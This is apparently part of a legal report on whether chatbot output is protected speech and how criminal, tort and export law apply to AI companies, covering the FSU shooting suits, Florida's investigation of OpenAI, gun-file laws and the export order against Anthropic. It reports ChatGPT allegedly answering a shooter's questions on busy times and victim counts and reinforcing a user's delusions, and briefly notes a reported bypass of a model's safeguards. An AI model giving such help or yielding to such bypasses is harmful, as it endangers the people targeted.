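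Austin and Levy's rule is clear, but it excludes too much. A campaigner who uses software to translate her leaflet into a language she can't read does not know exactly what the translation says, but surely she is still speaking when she hands it out. Salib's position is easier to defend because it gives output some protection. He thinks the First Amendment applies less strictly to tools and activities that help people speak and listen, so the student would have some claim, though a weaker one than if she were reading a textbook.

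Specialists also look for a position between the two sides. At a September panel of the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, rejected both extremes. She said that some of what developers do to build chatbots is expressive, and that the greatest First Amendment danger is officials trying to control what information people see.

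Protection looks obvious when the example is the cyanide answer and perverse when it is the last reply to Sewell Setzer, but a court deciding whether output is speech has to decide for both. It may be easier to accept that both are speech and then distinguish them by what the state is trying to regulate.

### What a state could do under each answer

Suppose a state bans chatbots from explaining how any poison works. If the output is protected, the ban has to pass strict scrutiny, and it would probably fail. Preventing murder is a compelling interest, but the ban would also keep answers from nurses and worried parents while leaving the same facts in libraries, and the state could instead punish people who knowingly help a poisoner. Lyons expects courts to strike down limits on what chatbots say about self-harm, as well as laws that require them to be politically neutral. Disclosure and privacy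 rules would have a better chance of surviving because they would more likely face intermediate scrutiny.

If the output is not protected, the poison ban would almost certainly stand, because a legislature could reasonably think it might save lives. Legislatures could also regulate political output. Bloomberg Government reports a warning that a government could require chatbots to recognise only two genders, and Volokh gives the example of a law against output that criticises the government. Supporters of safety regulation who hope courts will deny protection should take these examples seriously, because state legislatures disagree about which answers are dangerous. Salib's lighter review might stop the worst such laws, but no court has adopted it.

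General tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, is harder to predict. A duty to take reasonable care looks content-neutral because it applies to everybody, whatever they say, but Lyons argues that a neutral law can still punish a message. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the father of a dead marine sued protesters who had picketed his son's funeral with anti-gay signs. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment barred his claim, even though it was an ordinary one for emotional distress. Lyons thinks Garcia's claims would have failed in the same way, since the alleged harm came from what the chatbot said. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* similarly expects the First Amendment to defeat most tort claims, unless the plaintiff can meet the demanding test for incitement.

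Dobson Santiago is more optimistic about plaintiffs' chances. He thinks a claim about missing age checks can survive because it does not punish an idea. Conway drew a similar line when she let product claims proceed only over defects in the app. He concedes that the distinction is hard to apply to chatbots. If a company designs a character to keep a lonely teenager talking, the alleged defect is largely what the character says to him.

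Defamation claims would survive in either case, because defamation is an unprotected category of speech. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had falsely called a radio host an embezzler. The Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, found that the host could not show actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. The Supreme Court derived that requirement from the First Amendment, so Cason gave OpenAI a constitutional defence designed for publishers, without discussing whether ChatGPT's output was speech. Two days later, Conway declined to call a chatbot's output speech.

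### Rulings since Garcia

In August 2026 Judge Edward Davila, a federal judge in San Jose, refused to block a California law that restricts personalised feeds for children. Meta, YouTube and TikTok had argued that the feeds were their own expression. Davila found that the companies' reliance on the algorithms' "number-crunching capabilities is not an expressive judgment" (quoted in Techdirt, *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, 2026). He also likened the feeds to a mirror of users' own interests, according to Stanciuc's *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (2026).

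A state could use this reasoning against an AI company, because a language model also predicts what should come next and shapes its replies to the user. The comparison is imperfect because Davila ruled on how companies select posts, whereas a chatbot produces the text itself, which a reader can agree with or doubt. He also ruled at an early stage and found only that the companies had not yet shown their feeds to be expressive. The Third Circuit had taken the opposite view in *Anderson v. TikTok*, treating TikTok's recommendations as the company's own expression.

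A challenge to a Minnesota law came closer to a ruling on AI output. xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued to block the state's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes sexualised images of real people. The company argued that the legislature had left out nearly everything that led the court to uphold the earlier law in *Casillas*, including any requirement that the person in the image had not consented. Techdirt's example is a woman who asks Grok to show her in a bikini instead of a sundress, which the law would apparently forbid. If a court applies strict scrutiny, the state will find omissions like these difficult to defend.

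The judge has not yet ruled on the First Amendment argument. He refused a temporary order and then a longer injunction, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that he found the balance of equities, meaning the harm each side would suffer from an order, to weigh "heavily in favor of the state." A company with a good constitutional argument may therefore have to obey a law for months or years before a court considers that argument.

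No appeals court appears to have decided by December 2026 whether a model's output is speech. The next rulings may come from lawsuits over violence and suicide. A California court is handling about a dozen cases against OpenAI together, and others concern the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. In one of those, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow of a man killed there has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. If she proves that, the judge may not need to decide whether chatbots' answers are speech in general, because speech that forms part of a crime is unprotected whoever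 produces it.

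## How a criminal law that requires knowledge or intent applies to a company's model

Most content-specific offences require a guilty mind, so to prosecute anyone over a chatbot's words, the state has to prove that somebody had one. If a chatbot helps someone plan an attack, the user has a guilty mind, but the law does not treat the model as having one, and probably nobody at the company saw the conversation. In April 2026 Florida's attorney general began investigating whether OpenAI could still be criminally responsible, after ChatGPT answered questions from a man accused of a mass shooting.

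### The guilty mind, and the gap that a model leaves

Most ordinary criminal statutes require the defendant to have acted knowingly, according to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers on criminal liability for generative AI. A defendant acts knowingly if he is aware of the facts that make his conduct criminal, even if he does not realise it is illegal. Other offences require more than knowledge, or less.

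| Mental state | What it means | What it might look like at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wanting the crime to happen | Staff build a feature to help users make bombs |
| Knowledge | Awareness of the facts that make the act criminal | A reviewer reads a user's plan and leaves his account open |
| Wilful blindness | Suspecting a fact and deliberately avoiding proof of it | Managers switch off a warning system because of what it keeps finding |
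| Recklessness | Consciously ignoring a serious and unjustified risk | Managers ignore repeated reports that the model helps poisoners |
| Negligence | Missing a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | Nobody tests how the model answers violent users |

Negligence is the usual standard in civil lawsuits but rarely enough for a criminal conviction.

The Constitution is one reason for requiring a guilty mind when a crime consists of distributing material. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. The Court reasoned that under such a law a bookseller would sell only books he had inspected, and the public would lose access to many lawful ones. An AI company liable regardless of knowledge would be in a worse position, because it can't inspect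 its model's answers in advance. Its safest course would be to make the model refuse whole subjects.

Asking a chatbot for help with a crime excuses the user no more than asking a human accomplice would, but it is harder to decide who, if anyone, is guilty of giving the help. *When The AI Says To Kill* (McHugh, 2026) discusses Michelle Carter, whom a Massachusetts court sentenced in 2017 to 15 months in prison for urging her boyfriend to kill himself. If a chatbot sends similar messages, no person has done what Carter did. Adam Kunz, a former lawyer who studies cults, told McHugh that coercion requires intent, which AI cannot yet have.

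### What ChatGPT allegedly told the Florida suspect

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a 20-year-old student, and he pleaded not guilty, according to JBizNews' *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged ChatGPT Role in Florida State University Mass Shooting*. Orlando Weekly reports that journalists at the *Florida Phoenix* reviewed 13,000 messages between Ikner and ChatGPT, the last sent minutes before the attack.

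Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the shooting, sued OpenAI and Ikner in federal court in May 2026. Her complaint, *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), quotes chat logs that Florida police had obtained. It alleges that ChatGPT identified guns from photos Ikner uploaded and explained how to operate them. When he asked when the student union was busiest, ChatGPT answered weekday lunchtimes, from about 11:30. The shooting began at 11:57 on a Thursday. He also asked how many victims a school shooting needs to make national news, and ChatGPT gave a rough figure. On the day of the attack he asked how the country would react to a shooting at FSU and what would happen to the shooter, and it answered both questions.

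OpenAI says that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from many public sources and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity" (quoted in Click2Houston's *Lawsuit blames ChatGPT maker OpenAI for bot helping plan a mass shooting* (2026)). This fairly describes some of the individual answers, such as the union's busy hours, which any campus guide might give. It is a weaker defence of the conversations as a whole, because Ikner also discussed suicide, his loneliness and earlier school shootings, according to the complaint. But there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI had read the conversations before the attack. According to WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting*, the company said it identified the account only after learning of the attack, and then contacted the police.

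### The criminal investigation

James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI and ChatGPT on 21 April 2026. Under Florida law, a person who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime is as guilty as the one who commits it. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes him as saying that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder".

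A person who had given Ikner the same answers as ChatGPT would not obviously be guilty as an accomplice, because Florida's standard jury instructions require an accomplice to have consciously intended the crime to happen. A librarian who told him when the union was busy would be innocent. A friend who had answered all his questions would struggle to persuade a jury that he suspected nothing, but he would not be an accomplice unless he meant to help. ChatGPT had received everything the friend would have heard, but prosecutors would still have to find a human being who had the intent.

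The subpoenas suggest that they are looking for one. The subpoenas cover OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats and on reporting crimes to the police, its organisation charts, and a list of employees who work on ChatGPT. Uthmeier is considering charges against the corporation itself, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026). OpenAI denies responsibility.

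No charges against OpenAI appear to have followed by early December 2026. The state has been more active in civil court. In June it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over consumer protection, and in September a federal judge returned the case to Florida's courts (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). Later that month, Uthmeier asked a court in Highlands County to stop OpenAI's development work (WLRN, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*, 2026). He also wants legislation that includes criminal penalties (WFSU, *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes*, 2026), which suggests some doubt about whether the existing law is enough.

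### Finding knowledge inside a company

The Supreme Court held in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909) that a company is criminally liable for what employees do within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. In that case, a railway's traffic manager had paid illegal rebates to favoured customers. Some courts also treat a company as knowing the sum of what its employees know, as the First Circuit did with a bank in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Under either case, a prosecutor would still need to show that employees knew the relevant facts, so a chat log on OpenAI's servers that no employee has read would not by itself prove that the company knew what it contained.

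A court could instead treat the model as if it were an employee. An article in Just Security predicts that companies will face more criminal liability through AI systems that act on their behalf, and suggests that courts would then ask whether an act fell within the scope of the AI's "employment". A loose civil precedent is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own mistake about fares. But the passenger only had to show carelessness. When a company is criminally liable for an employee's act, the law attributes the employee's guilty mind to the company along with the act. A model has no guilty mind to attribute, unless a court also decides that software can know or intend something.

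Courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court described it as believing that a fact is highly probable and taking deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A company might meet that test if it stopped scanning private conversations because the scans kept finding planned attacks, but not if it left them unread to protect users' privacy. A prosecutor would usually have to show deliberate ignorance about a particular crime, and OpenAI's awareness that some of its many users are dangerous does not show that it deliberately avoided learning about Ikner.

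Recklessness suits a developer's situation better because it concerns a risk and does not require knowledge of a particular user. But prosecutors have had little success with it against manufacturers. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a fire caused by the fuel tank of a Ford Pinto. The state argued that executives had known of the defect and put savings first, but the jury acquitted the company. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and charged the backup driver, who had been watching a streaming service.

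Just Security contrasts these cases with *People v. Knoller* (2007), in which a woman's dogs killed a neighbour after about thirty earlier incidents and repeated warnings. California's supreme court held that she could be guilty of murder if she knew she was endangering somebody's life. Just Security argues that a developer would be in a comparable position if it received repeated, credible warnings that people were using its model for specific, imminent and serious harm, and still chose not to adopt feasible safeguards.

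The bomb-making law requires intent or knowledge, so recklessness would not be enough. A prosecutor who could prove only recklessness would have to charge a general offence such as manslaughter and convince a jury that the company caused the deaths even though somebody else decided to shoot.

### Aiding and abetting

The Florida investigation is based on aiding and abetting, which requires the most culpable mental state. Under federal law, the accomplice must take an active step to further the crime and want it to succeed.

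The Supreme Court applied similar principles in a civil case, *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, arguing that the companies knew the group was using their services and did too little to stop it. The Court unanimously ruled against them because aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", and the companies had only given the group the same service as everyone else.

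A chatbot company participates more than Twitter did, because ChatGPT wrote answers to Ikner's questions, while Twitter wrote nothing for the Islamic State. This supports a finding of "participation" but not a finding that the participation was "conscious", because no person at OpenAI chose those answers.

Two federal prosecutions show how courts look for evidence of purpose. Staff at Backpage, a classified-ads site, edited prostitution advertisements to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past its moderators. Two executives pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three more. FedEx carried parcels for illegal online pharmacies after officials had warned it several times, but the Justice Department dropped its case four days into the trial. Just Security concludes that the factors that matter are how detailed the help was, whether the company gave criminals special treatment, and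 how far it built its business around them.

On that approach, only the detail of the answers counts against OpenAI, which offered Ikner the same product as everyone else and did not design it for killers. That detail is weaker evidence than the edits to advertisements were at Backpage. When an employee rewrites an illegal advertisement, the edits are evidence of what the employee wanted, whereas a model gives detailed answers to almost everyone.

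In *Cox v. Sony* (2026), a copyright case, the Supreme Court took much the same position. Record companies had sued the internet provider Cox for continuing to serve subscribers after repeated notices that they were pirating music. The Court held that knowing about the piracy did not make Cox liable. The record companies had to show that Cox intended its service to be used for infringement, by proving that it had encouraged piracy or tailored the service to it. The ruling does not govern murder cases, but AI companies can cite it whenever a plaintiff relies on a company's general knowledge that its product is misused. Plaintiffs can reply that Cox supplied only a connection and did not write the music.

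Federal prosecutors have taken a similar position on digital assets. Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said in August 2025 that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". His policy does not bind Florida.

### The widow's lawsuit

Joshi's claims against OpenAI include defective design, failure to warn and negligent entrustment (giving a dangerous thing to someone likely to misuse it). For claims like these, it can be enough that the company should have known of the danger, and she does not have to prove that it wanted anyone to die.

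OpenAI denies that it could have known of the gunman's plans and argues that it had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360. It later asked the court to dismiss three suits over the shooting, arguing that it isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In July, a survivor had filed another suit, *Mall v. OpenAI Foundation*, which also names Altman.

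The argument about duty has strong support in American law. People generally have no obligation to warn others about what a third person may do, unless they have a special relationship with that person or the potential victim. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's supreme court required psychotherapists to take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient threatens. Not every state has followed it. The therapist in *Tarasoff* had concluded that his patient was dangerous, and OpenAI says it had no chance to reach such a conclusion.

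Joshi's complaint treats this ignorance as the defect. It alleges that the conversations "would have led any thinking human to conclude" that Ikner was planning an attack, and that a properly designed system would have connected them and alerted a human reviewer. To establish a duty, the complaint relies partly on OpenAI's stated mission of developing safe AI for humanity, which looks weak because a broad mission statement is not a definite promise to anyone. The design argument is stronger, but accepting it would require companies to analyse months of private conversations and decide which lonely users with an interest in guns are dangerous. Joshi also rejects OpenAI's free-speech defence. As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled on the requests for dismissal.

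### What a warning changes

OpenAI can't as easily claim ignorance in a lawsuit that an anonymous woman filed in San Francisco on 9 April 2026. Her complaint, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions*, alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and clients. In August 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and shut it down. An employee reviewed the account the next day, called the shutdown a mistake and restored it, although the chats named people he was targeting. The woman reported him herself in November. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but, she says, did nothing. Police arrested the man in January on charges that included communicating bomb threats.

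OpenAI says it first learned of the situation on 8 April and suspended the account then, which is hard to reconcile with what she says about the November report. On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the man locked out until 6 May and to give her lawyers the chat logs (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). This emergency order does not decide who is liable.

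If the woman's allegations are true, at least one employee knew what was in the account and others at the company knew about her complaint. Those facts would greatly help a negligence claim but would help a prosecutor less. An employee who honestly but foolishly judged the man harmless did not know that he was dangerous, and *Cox* and the FedEx case suggest that serving a customer after a warning is not the same as intending to help him break the law.

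Volokh doubts that most of her civil claims will succeed either. Courts rarely award damages for negligence that causes only emotional distress, and she also faces First Amendment precedents on harmful speech, such as the Sixth Circuit's rejection of a suit that blamed video games for a 14-year-old's murders. He thinks a claim for negligent defamation might work, but she has not made one. But the precedents fit her case imperfectly, because the makers of those games knew nothing about the boy, while she claims in part that OpenAI restored access for a man its own system had flagged.

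A shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, raises the same issue in a more serious form. In February 2026 a teenager killed eight people there and wounded 25. McHugh reports that in the preceding months about a dozen OpenAI employees had suggested reporting her to the police, because they thought her messages about gun violence were a credible threat. The company's leaders decided that the messages did not meet their criteria for reporting. In the lawsuits that followed, OpenAI can dispute what those employees should have concluded, but it will struggle to deny that they saw the danger. Their warnings could persuade a jury that the leaders consciously ignored a risk. The company could answer that it considered the risk and applied a general standard in good faith.

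Canadian criminal law is also better suited to such a case. For crimes of negligence, section 22.1 of the Criminal Code lets prosecutors combine the conduct of several people in an organisation if the responsible senior officers departed markedly from a reasonable standard of care. A prosecutor would not need to find one guilty employee, but would probably still have to show that OpenAI had a legal duty to report the teenager.

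These cases also give companies a reason not to monitor conversations. If a company scans conversations and has people review them, it acquires knowledge that plaintiffs and prosecutors can use against it. It may escape liability by never looking, unless courts accept Joshi's argument that failing to look is itself a defect.

### Whether companies should be liable without intent

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that because AI programs have no intentions, the law should hold the people and companies that build and use them to objective standards, such as reasonable care to reduce a known risk. Courts would not need to determine what the program or its maker intended. If a chatbot defamed someone, a court would ask what precautions its maker took. Companies would no longer benefit from avoiding knowledge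 of what their models do, since an ignorant company could still have been careless.

Ayres and Balkin write mainly about civil law, and their proposal is much harder to accept for crimes. Just Security notes that criminal law generally reserves punishment for deliberate wrongdoing. It says it does not advocate expanding criminal liability, though it expects aggressive prosecutors to try lower standards such as deliberate indifference. Volokh objects to objective standards even in civil cases about speech. When a jury weighs the burden of a precaution against the harm it might have prevented, speakers have no clear rule in advance, and he expects them to censor themselves.

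His objection is weaker against a specific duty than against a general duty to be careful. Federal law already requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they actually know of it, and fines those that knowingly and wilfully fail to do so. A similar duty to report credible threats of violence would let prosecutors ask what employees knew and whether they reported it, without having to prove that anyone at the company wanted the crime to happen.

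## Instructions about weapons and drugs

US law punishes instructions about bombs and drugs mainly when someone gives them to help with a crime, so most cases depend on the speaker's mental state. A few weapons laws control the information itself, whatever the speaker intended. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, withdraw two models for nearly three weeks.

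### Bomb-making instructions

Section 842(p), the federal law on bomb-making instructions, went through three Congresses before it passed, partly because of worries about the First Amendment. According to the Congressional Research Service, a Justice Department report helped the law's supporters by finding that terrorists' "cookbooks" were readily available, including on the internet. Because the material was already so easy to find, a general ban would probably have achieved little.

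The section covers destructive devices and weapons of mass destruction as well as ordinary explosives, so it applies to some of the chatbot answers that worry AI companies most. The Congressional Research Service also thought a court might extend it beyond making and using a weapon, to advice on getting the ingredients or escaping afterwards. A chatbot's answer could therefore quite easily count as the forbidden act.

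The mental-state requirement is much harder to meet. Suppose a stranger asks a chatbot how demolition charges work and gets an accurate answer. The company did not intend the answer to serve a violent crime, because nobody there formed any intention about it. The company also knows of no violent plan, because miners, students and crime novelists ask the same question. If the stranger adds that he wants to blow up a courthouse, the answer looks much worse, but he has told only the software, so the company probably lacks the required knowledge until an employee reads the conversation.

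Section 842(p) poses a greater legal risk to people who adapt a model for a violent purpose. Someone who fine-tuned a model on weapons manuals and gave it to a group he knew was planning a bombing would be in much the same legal position as someone who gave the group the manuals.

### A publisher that admitted its intent

In the best-known American case about criminal instructions, relatives of three murder victims sued the book publisher Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. James Perry, a contract killer, had murdered a woman, her disabled son and the son's nurse in Maryland in 1993. Police found a copy of Paladin's *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors* in his home. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc*, Paladin had written its catalogue advertisement to entice criminals to buy the book and follow it.

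According to Hauprich's *A Triple Homicide, a Book Publisher, and the First Amendment*, the question for the Fourth Circuit was whether the First Amendment barred such a lawsuit. Paladin had made an unusual concession to get a quick ruling on that question. It agreed, for that purpose only, that it had intended the book to help criminals, had known would-be killers would use it, and had assisted Perry. It argued that the First Amendment still protected it. The trial judge agreed, but the Fourth Circuit reversed in 1997, and Paladin settled before a trial.

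AI companies are unlikely to make that concession. The case still helps plaintiffs somewhat, because the Fourth Circuit added that a jury could have inferred Paladin's intent without the concession, from the book's stated purpose, its encouragement of murder, its marketing and its lack of any obvious lawful use. None of this describes a general-purpose model, which companies sell for homework, email and programming.

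The Fourth Circuit also thought that the First Amendment might bar liability when a publisher could merely foresee that somebody would misuse its information. That is a problem for Vandana Joshi, whose suit over the Florida State University shooting rests largely on what OpenAI should have foreseen. She can cite *Rice* to show that instructions may lose First Amendment protection, but her case under it would be stronger with evidence that OpenAI wanted to help killers.

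### Technical data and the published exception

Export rules restrict technical information based on its content and who receives it, so a company's good intentions matter much less. The State Department controls military technology under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department controls "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to the Second Circuit (2020), the ITAR licensing requirement covers data needed to design, make, maintain or modify a defence article, unless the data is in the public domain. Giving such data to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a "deemed export".

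Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that export control rules already apply to chatbots, because the rules define controlled information by its function, not by who or what produced it. It describes tests in which Law Reform Institute researchers, working with an ITAR specialist, asked models from four leading US developers straightforward questions. Every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR-controlled in at least one category of weapon. The researchers did not build anything to check the answers, so the tests do not show that the information would have worked.

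The article treats the company that develops and deploys a model as the exporter, because the company decides who gets access. Civil penalties for export violations do not depend on fault, so a company could be liable even if a user had tricked its model into answering. Export law could therefore be much harsher than section 842(p) on a company that knew nothing about the conversation.

Most answers should still be lawful because they repeat published facts. The law is less clear when a model combines facts from, say, thirty public papers into a design that appears in none of them. Just Security argues persuasively that such a design may not count as published. If an engineer at a defence company worked out the same design from the same papers, her employer could not safely email it abroad just because the papers were public.

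A company might reply that information is public if a public chatbot will give it to anyone who asks. Just Security rejects that argument because each answer goes to one person, whereas publication means release to an unlimited audience. That reasoning seems right for a design the model has produced once, but less convincing if thousands of users could get the same design by asking. Still, a regulator would probably not welcome a rule that let a company avoid control by giving the information to more people.

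The two sets of rules also define public information differently. ITAR's public-domain exception covers information released through particular channels, such as bookshops, libraries and university research, while the EAR exception also covers information on any website open to the public. A model's developer would have to know which rules apply, whether the answer adds anything to its sources, and who is asking. A transfer to a Canadian in Canada might need no licence, while the same transfer to a South African in the United States might need one. An expert can spend hours classifying a single item, but a chatbot has to answer in seconds. A company that wanted to be certain of complying would have to make its model refuse questions about large parts of aerospace and advanced manufacturing.

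### Files that print guns

New Jersey's law on gun files also applies regardless of what the recipient plans to do. Since 2018, it has been a crime to distribute, to anyone in the state without a gun manufacturer's licence, digital files that may be used to program a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. The law could apply to a company whose model generated such a file for a New Jersey hobbyist. It should not cover a prose explanation of how printed guns work, because the offence concerns instructions in the form of a "digital model".

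Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes gun files, challenged the law under the First Amendment and lost in February 2026. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) wrote for the Third Circuit that the First Amendment can cover computer code but does not cover "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent". Courts must consider the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what, if anything, the code communicates. The company had not described its files in enough detail for the judges to apply this test, so they upheld the dismissal of its case.

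Under Krause's test, a chatbot's explanation written in English for a person to read looks expressive, while a file that goes straight to a printer looks functional. Step-by-step instructions are harder to classify. Krause compared gun files with aeronautical charts, which courts treat as products, and cited the law professor Robert Post's view that charts invite their users to depend on them instead of thinking for themselves. A plaintiff could make the same argument about a chatbot's step-by-step instructions.

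The Sixth Circuit took a broader view in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), where it protected source code in general and considered the code's function only when deciding how strictly to review the law. Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asks the Supreme Court to resolve the disagreement, and argues that the files only store information and cannot make anything by themselves. New Jersey at first declined to respond, but the Court asked it to. The Supreme Court's docket in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) shows that the state filed its opposition on 25 November. The company won another case in August 2026, but that case concerned unfinished gun parts, not files, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026).

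Other states have started to follow New Jersey. News From The States' *More states restrict 3D-printed firearms* counts six that tightened their rules on printed or untraceable guns in 2026, some by limiting the distribution of files. New York now bans distributing gun design files, or possessing them with the intention of making guns without a licence, according to The Reload's *New York Bans Digital Gun Files* (2026). Colorado's legislators removed a similar ban on sharing files after the governor threatened a veto, Nick Coltrain reported in the *Denver Post*. EFF's *Don't Repeat NY's 3D Printing Blunder* says the reason was concern about the First Amendment. California has instead sued several people and organisations, accusing them of unlawfully distributing code for printed guns (California Attorney General, *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al*).

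These laws could lead AI companies to geofence their models. Defense Distributed already screens its customers and refuses to send files to unlicensed people in New Jersey. An AI company could do the same, or more simply stop its model from producing gun files for anybody.

### The export order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic about its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He forbade the company to give any foreign national access to them without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

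Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds in the letter. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets the department tell a particular company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The first ground fits the order badly because Lutnick's ban also covered people who don't pose that risk, such as a Canadian accountant in Toronto.

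The letter controlled the models themselves, not particular outputs. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick named the two models but no controlled item that their answers might help somebody build. Before the letter became public, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) had considered what such an order might cover. A model's weights, the numbers that make it work, fit export law best, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. Dangerous outputs might qualify as controlled technology if they contained the information needed to develop a controlled item. It was much less clear that using a model remotely was an export at all.

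The Commerce Department had said for years, including in three advisory opinions about cloud software, that remote access to software was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which it would hardly need if it already had that power. A customer who sends a prompt also never sees the model's weights or source code. The department's best argument for treating access as an export is probably distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But the *Harvard Law Review* essay points out that the rules on deemed exports exclude compiled software, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

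The order cut off users' access to the models for every subject, although the government's concern was about some of their outputs. Someone had reported a way to get past Fable's safeguards and obtain help with finding software flaws. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, described the result as making a cyberweapon operable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the demonstration had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

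The department let approved organisations use Mythos again on 26 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable returned worldwide the next day. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks and to cooperate with the government.

No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that runs the controls, told a House committee that no review by other departments had been necessary. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the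 models". Companies have to take that warning seriously when deciding how cautious to make their next models, even if the legal theory behind it is weak.

### Selling, encouraging and advising on drugs

Federal drug law concentrates on transactions. Section 843(c) of Title 21, which Congress added in 2008 through the Ryan Haight Act, bans online advertisements for illegal drug sales but applies only to people who act knowingly or intentionally. An AI company comes closest to violating it when its chatbot directs a user to an unlicensed seller. If the model found the seller's page through a web search, however, prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone at the company knew.

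The ban exempts mere advocacy, so a chatbot does not break it by telling a user that ecstasy is wonderful. Some other countries punish favourable talk about drugs.

Advice on how much of a drug to take also usually falls outside the federal offences. The facilitation offence in section 843(b) requires help with a drug felony, and federal law normally treats possession for personal use as a lesser crime. In *Abuelhawa v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a man who phoned a dealer to buy small amounts of cocaine for himself had not facilitated the dealer's felony. A chatbot that advises such a buyer on his dose is even less involved in the sale.

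Instructions for making drugs are riskier, since manufacture is a felony. In *United States v. Barnett* (1982), the Ninth Circuit rejected the First Amendment defence of a man accused of helping drug makers by selling instructions for PCP through the post. As with bombs, prosecutors would still need evidence of what the seller knew and intended.

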